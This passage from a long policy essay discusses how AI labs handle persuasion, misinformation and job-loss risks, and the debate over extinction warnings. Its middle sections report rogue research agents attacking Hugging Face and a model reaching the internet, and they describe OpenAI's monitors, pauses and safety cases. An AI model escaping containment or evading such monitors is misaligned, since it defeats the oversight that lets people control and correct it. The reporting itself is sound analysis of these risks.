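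| Measurable | Partly; experiments measure changes of opinion, not the effect on a society | Partly; tests show which tasks AI can do, not whom employers will dismiss |
| Severe | Possible but not shown | Possible; if 5 million people lost jobs paying $60,000, they would lose $300 billion a year |
| Net new | Arguably, since one person could not hold millions of conversations in 2021 | Arguably, since earlier machines affected fewer occupations at once |
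| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not, though a country can't easily rerun an election | Usually not, since it builds up over years and governments can replace lost income |

Misinformation and job displacement have most trouble meeting the last criterion, but neither clearly fails it. Misinformation that changes a voter's opinion the day before an election can affect the vote even if the opinion would have changed back within months. The lasting job loss Amodei fears might also be irreversible, although income support would make up for part of it. Employers and customers would gain some of the $300 billion workers would lose, so not all of it would be damage to the economy.

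The criteria work best for sudden disasters that begin with something a single model can do. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles, would count as irremediable if nobody could undo it. But it would probably not count as measurable, because examining one model doesn't show how much a society depends on AI.

OpenAI's other argument was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but replied that this did not relieve the company of responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, and argued that no public-education campaign would make such a model safe to release. OpenAI's own model o3 evaluated the company's argument, called it "logically coherent but strategically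 unconvincing" and recommended at least keeping persuasion under research.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its 2025 framework because it did not meet the framework's five criteria. But the framework also has a separate list of "research categories" for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, including nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI. The criteria don't explain why OpenAI left persuasion off this list too. The list does include attacks in which a model tricks people into giving it access, and models that deceive their overseers. The framework therefore still covers persuasion as a way for AI to break in or escape oversight, but not as a way to sway the public.

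In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI has since published guidelines for training, an account of its safeguards at each stage of a model's life and a proposal for thresholds shared between labs. These look like parts of a new framework, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a complete replacement by early December. All of them are about containing and monitoring powerful models, and there is no sign that OpenAI will return persuasion to the framework.

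### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. This is narrower than misinformation, since a faked photograph of a flooded polling station wouldn't count, but it also covers manipulation that uses true statements.

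Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised the risk but said nobody yet understood the ability well enough to make commitments about it. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated AI research. It also dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards already in place, and put more weight on public goals and regular risk reports.

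Three leading labs thus drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Their disagreement is reasonable, given how much smaller persuasion effects are in everyday use than in experiments. It also shows that a company can drop a category from its list because of how it defines a serious risk, without any new finding that the danger has shrunk.

European law partly overrides these choices. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

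OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for European regulators, although its own Preparedness Framework leaves it out. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the European code and California's law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework. Job displacement is not among the European code's four risks.

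### Usage rules, account bans and labels

Companies address misinformation mostly after they release a model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI lists three measures that would replace the persuasion threshold: its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to deceive voters.

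These rules bind only a company's own customers. A campaign can still make a fake video with another firm's tool or with an open model on its own computers. Bans also tend to come late. By the time OpenAI closed the accounts behind the Iranian operation described earlier, the operation had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. A ban can still make a propagandist's work harder, and the published investigations help other companies find related accounts.

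Labels are meant to work no matter who the user is. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group whose standard attaches a signed record to a file, showing which tool made the file and how someone edited it. The company has also supported bills on such records in Florida and California. Anyone can check that a record is genuine, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms strip it out when a user uploads the file. Google's SynthID instead hides a pattern in the image itself. The pattern survives more kinds of editing, but detecting it requires the right software.

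In October 2025 the *Washington Post* tested eight social media platforms by uploading an AI-generated video that carried a record of its origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description, where few people would look. The companies that make the generators had attached the labels, but the labels failed because the platforms didn't show them.

Labels that people do see have mixed effects. In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, even if the headline was true or written by a human. The effect was about a third as strong as that of labelling a headline false. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most people believed the label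 saying that an AI wrote them, but the arguments were just as persuasive with the label as without it.

These results make sense, because such labels describe how a picture was made, not whether it is true. Partial labelling may also do harm. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when some false stories carried warnings, people trusted the false stories without warnings more. If a platform labelled 60 of 100 fakes, the other 40 might become more convincing. Labelling helps journalists and investigators trace files, but there is little evidence that it protects ordinary voters.

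Companies have publicly set aside small sums for this work. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI and deceptive content. That figure excludes what the companies spend on their own investigators, which is probably far more.

### Measuring job losses and paying for them

Anthropic's main programme on jobs is its Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for. In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei argues that governments should measure much more, because they hold employment and tax records that no AI company can see. Measurement doesn't prevent job losses, but the disputes over young workers' employment show how hard it is to design a policy without good data.

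OpenAI puts more emphasis on training. In September 2025 it promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and announced a platform to match them with employers. The training could help a bookkeeper whose next employer wants someone who can supervise AI, but it does less for one whose work AI does without supervision. It also teaches millions of people to use OpenAI's products.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest experiment on replacing lost income. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week on average, so the money didn't cause them to stop working. The $1,000 payments totaled $36 million. Paying 10 million displaced workers the same monthly amount would cost $120 billion a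 year, which only a government could sustain.

Amodei directs his proposals on job displacement at governments. Wage insurance would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job. If a claims handler on $60,000 found new work at $40,000, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay $10,000 a year. Tax incentives could reward employers for keeping staff, and grants could pay for retraining. If demand for labour fell permanently, the state could provide a basic income or give every citizen a share of the country's capital. Amodei accepts that such policies would make markets less efficient, but thinks the productivity gains from AI would probably cover the cost. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic published a separate framework on job losses alongside the essay and said it would back the framework with significant funding.

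The same essay treats other dangers much more strictly. Amodei wants independent experts to test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aeroplane. He insists that this power cover only those four risks, partly so that officials can't use it to favour their friends. A regulator therefore couldn't block a model because it would put call-centre workers out of work or flood an election with fakes.

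Companies have good reasons to treat job displacement differently. Employers decide whether to cut staff, so a developer can't learn from testing a model how many people will lose their jobs. The same model may also create work elsewhere. Blocking it would deny everyone its benefits to protect some workers, whom the government could compensate instead. A lab that held back a useful model on its own would mostly hand the business to a competitor.

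But compensation depends on legislatures, and Amodei complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. A company can release a model as soon as its tests are finished, whereas wage insurance needs a law, a budget and an agency. The companies also have little commercial reason to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A market that large would presumably include a lot of work that people are now paid to do. Amodei says Anthropic encourages customers to do more with their existing staff instead of cutting jobs, but customers don't have to follow that advice.

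OpenAI's framework does test whether AI can do one particular job. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tracks this because it could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to oversee it. The test does not measure the effect on engineers' jobs.

### OpenAI's pauses

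OpenAI's 2023 framework explicitly included existential risk among the catastrophes it covered, but no version of the framework has a threshold for extinction itself. Engineers can't test a model for extinction, so they test for abilities that might lead to it. A model is rated Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research, for instance by making progress in four weeks that took about 20 weeks in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

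The framework did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model behind most of the attack, because it underestimated what that model could do. The company then stopped parts of its research three times.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face |
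| Announced on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | The attack, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. In July the company took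 nine days to link its agents to the break-in, so responding within an hour would be a large improvement if the detectors flag the right activity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company was also training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone or something has to give that order first, so stopping the output this way doesn't help against behaviour that goes unnoticed.

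Monitoring is one of the few safety measures with a published estimate of the computing it requires. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the figure does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. An earlier OpenAI pledge shows why such figures need checking. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

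The pauses hurt OpenAI, which competes closely with Anthropic, but they lasted for days or weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. They may also have hurt it less than they seemed to, since Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

### Safety cases

OpenAI now wants to write down the argument for safety before it continues a large training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Builders of safety-critical systems have long used safety cases.

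The main claim in a simple safety case for a training run might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. That could rest on two smaller claims, that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would stop it quickly if it did. The evidence for the first might be a month of attempted break-outs by a hostile AI system, and the evidence for the second might be a series of surprise drills. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weakest piece of evidence. If OpenAI had needed such a case in June 2026, someone would have had to explain why agents had already reached the internet in May.

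A safety case is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave under a heavier lorry, but a more capable model may do things that no earlier model did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges this difficulty. In September the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to make the practices official. If the people who want to train a model also write its safety case, someone outside the company should check the case.

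### Outside evaluators

Companies let outsiders test some of their models. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, hacking and laboratory planning. The list doesn't include effects on voters or workers.

The access often comes with conditions. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed the findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It partly addresses this problem by stating that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

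In September, Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They would work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do at the banks they regulate, to check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. They might hear in May about a message board full of rogue agents that an evaluator who receives a finished model in August would miss. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. By November its evaluators had started work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry.

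Bank supervisors have legal powers and answer to the state. In contrast, a company that invites an evaluator can also ask them to leave, and the evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement.

### Amodei's plan to slow development

Embedded evaluators are the first step of a three-step plan to slow the improvement of AI models. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, with help from their governments. In the third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, particularly China. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

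In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

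In November he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would continue development.

OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and common standards for when development should slow or stop. He also announced OpenAI's support for four Californian bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. The bills cover independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for children who use companion chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. In December, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of capability limits and show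 that their safeguards work before passing each one. It left the first limit undefined, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Critics object to the plan for opposite reasons. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Amodei's June proposals would restrict the release of powerful AI, when the danger lies in developing it. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection because it came from a test inside OpenAI, which a power to block releases would not have stopped. The evaluators and speed limits that Amodei later proposed partly address the objection because they apply during training.

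Others doubt that the companies should be in charge of slowing down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Competing companies that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which is one reason the second step needs government help. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. If Congress set the limits and a public body enforced them, the companies would not need to negotiate the pace among themselves, but Congress has not yet passed such a law.

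## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about the harm AI does today. It is less clear whether such warnings divert money and lawmakers' attention, though most evidence is against a large shift. Critics add that AI companies issue the warnings for commercial gain. The companies do stand to gain, but people with nothing to sell have given similar warnings for decades.

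Critics often treat these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others. For example, a company might warn of extinction only to impress investors and leave public opinion unchanged. A sincere warning could still draw grants away from research on biased hiring software.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct test of the claim about public concern comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

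Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, each with the opening lines of a story. Others read five about harms AI is already causing, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics. Across the experiments, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their significance.

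The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise could be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

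One result did suggest that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% standard would produce about 3.5 false positives on average (69 × 0.05) even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It also did not recur in the third experiment, where the same rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

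In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. Those ratings are hard to take literally, since one of the harms is the end of humanity, and they suggest that some people use these scales to express general worry.

The experiments measured opinions immediately after people had read five headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of alarming ones. Participants could also rate every risk as a serious worry, whereas a minister with one hour for AI has to choose a subject. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people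 humanise AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

### Which dangers people fear most

Opinion polls cover a longer period but have no control group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Other worries did not fade in the meantime. Semafor describes a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly eight in ten expected it to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

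Which danger ranks first in a poll depends heavily on the question. The table draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026); an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll reported in KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026); and a YouGov survey about technology in general.

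| Poll | Subject of the question | Americans' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | The greater worry: people using AI to harm humanity, or AI agents doing so on their own | 52% people, 33% AI agents |
| Politico, September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate"; 17% were "almost certain" |
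| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Dangers that AI creates | 73% saw a high risk of hacking into secure systems; 65% feared significant job losses |
| YouGov | Concern about the effects of technology | 84% about misinformation, 41% about the end of the human race |

The headline figures for Americans' fear of extinction and of hacking are both 73%, higher than the figure for job losses, but they measure different levels of concern. Quinnipiac's figure for extinction includes people who were only somewhat concerned, while the October figure for hacking counts people who saw a high risk. Only 38% were very concerned about extinction, far below the figures for hacking and job losses.

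YouGov's comparison is fairer because people rated each danger in the same way. Twice as many worried about misinformation as about extinction. The survey wasn't limited to AI, so some of them may have been thinking of social media or nuclear weapons. A Clearer Thinking study focused on AI, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among its 16 concerns. Misinformation is still one of the public's biggest worries, although it has almost disappeared from the AI companies' own lists of dangers.

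Campaigners have found it hard to rouse people by talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages describe closer harms, such as lost work or damage to mental health. Most of these researchers work for advocacy groups that want the public to demand regulation, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. They finished the paper before the AI break-ins of 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote.

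Talk of extinction therefore probably doesn't make the public care less about present harms, at least in the United States and Britain.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply

The claim about money and regulation is harder to test. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues made an influential version of it on 31 March 2023 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the open letter that called for a six-month pause. The letter had cited their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which compared language models to parrots that string likely words together without understanding them. They objected that the letter directed attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing.

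They named three present harms: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that describing AI as a mind with its own intentions took too much responsibility away from its makers, and wrote that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, show people when media is synthetic, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering models' output.

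In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, said the letter promoted priorities that benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation.

In their reply, the four exaggerate when they say that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter included questions about propaganda and automated jobs, and they agreed with its call for watermarks on synthetic media. They disagreed with the letter mainly about who was to blame and whom the rules should protect. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil, likewise accepts that misinformation, effects on labour and safety are all risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

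The attack on Hugging Face made it harder to dismiss AI systems that act against their developers' wishes as imaginary. The argument about accountability has held up better, because OpenAI chose to run the agents involved without its usual safeguards, and blaming "rogue AI" can obscure that choice.

### The case for attending to both

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public discusses risk, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on extinction risk, but it doesn't determine how many should.

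Some present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's existing social and political effects could worsen other existential risks. For instance, if propaganda made two governments distrust each other, they might struggle to agree on limits for dangerous AI. Reducing the propaganda would then help with both the present harm and the later risk. This argument gives less reason to work on a harm such as stolen artwork, which has no obvious link to human survival.

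People on both sides have accepted that it is possible to be concerned about both. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the view of a working group of AI policy specialists that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported.

### Where money and laws have gone

Budgets and parliamentary time are limited, so extra money for research on extinction leaves less for other work. But that money could come from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from research on AI bias, and interest in one danger of AI could even attract money for others.

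The available grant records show no sudden loss of funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but gave no timeline.

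These figures are limited evidence, because foundations plan grants months ahead and the sums might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. They also date from 2023, so they can't rule out a slower shift since then.

Recent laws suggest that legislators have mostly added rules on catastrophic risk alongside rules on present harms. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. Legislators later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models and kept the rules on hiring and credit. In autumn 2025, California enacted a law on catastrophic risks from AI and, within weeks, another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The US Congress has acted first on a present harm, with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes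 it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023 when worry about extinction was prominent, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it held back American companies. General opposition to regulation can therefore do far more damage to protections against present harms than talk of extinction does by competing for attention.

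Specialist bodies provide better evidence that attention has been diverted. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026 to concentrate on the most advanced models. Governments set up these projects largely to study advanced AI, so their narrow focus is partly a division of labour, but it becomes a problem if nobody else has the money or authority to address other harms.

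So the claim about money and regulation has some support where specialist agendas are concerned, but little where legislation is.

### The charges of marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics charge that warnings of extinction serve as marketing, because calling a product powerful enough to end the world also implies that it is worth a great deal of money. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender describe "end-of-days hype" around firms whose technology already contributes to wrongful arrests and housing discrimination. Warnings about lost jobs can work the same way. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, notes that such statements may help justify AI companies' soaring valuations.

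Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit each year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million would spend half its revenue. The large company might welcome the law for that reason alone. How far a real law has this effect depends on whom it covers. California's statute applies only to models that take an enormous amount of computing to train, so most start-ups don't have to comply.

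*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks these charges into steps. If extinction talk distracts by attracting investment, it must have caused the investment, and the investment must then have drawn attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the rapid development that followed caused the worry about extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

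The idea of AI as an existential threat is also older than the companies. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical article on recent extinction claims, El Louadi (2025) traces the argument to work on an intelligence explosion by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. Musk wrote in 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman published his statement about the greatest threat to humanity's existence months before OpenAI was founded. It is therefore unlikely that either man invented the fear to sell a product. But both then founded AI companies, and they could profit from the fear even if they sincerely held it.

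Researchers with less to gain have reached similar conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before issuing his warnings, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Gebru and colleagues described academics as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That is a fair concern about professors whose laboratories depend on company money, but financial dependence doesn't explain warnings from people who give up well-paid work.

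One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads part of Anthropic's alignment research, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company trying to advertise its reliability would probably not choose that message.

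Support for binding rules is a better test of sincerity than a speech, because rules can cost the speaker money. Dario Amodei has called for government powers to block unsafe models, and OpenAI endorsed four California bills in 2026. But the New York legislator Alex Bores points out that technology companies often call for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cites OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Axios also quotes Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, admitting that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents.

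The charge of commercial gain is therefore partly right. Companies benefit from some warnings, and OpenAI's lobbying has at times contradicted its public statements. The claim that companies warn of extinction only or mainly for profit is much weaker, because profit doesn't explain why the fear is so old or why people outside the companies share it.

### Responses to the call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk backed him. If the companies wanted protective regulation from Washington, they did not get it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause that month, saying "the Chinese won't pause". These events can support either view of the companies. The companies asked for a restriction that would cost them money, but asking carries little risk when the government is likely to refuse.

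Independent analysts disagree. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology says people are right to sense that something dangerous is going on, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thinks existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood justifies.

Americans tended to distrust AI leaders without dismissing their warnings. Only 26% in the Politico poll thought the leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in those leaders, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These answers are consistent, because someone who believes a company's warning has good reason not to let the company regulate itself.

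Alarming language also harms the companies. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, and the authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would make humanity extinct. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He wanted the industry to explain how AI would benefit people and their families.

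Lehane's request is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear is simply good advertising. An investor may hear a warning as a promise of enormous profits, but a voter hearing the same words may oppose the next data centre, as 66% of Americans did in the October poll. Calmer language could also benefit OpenAI by reducing pressure for regulation as well as the risk of violence. Not all of its staff took Lehane's advice. Five months later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his warning about unsolved alignment.
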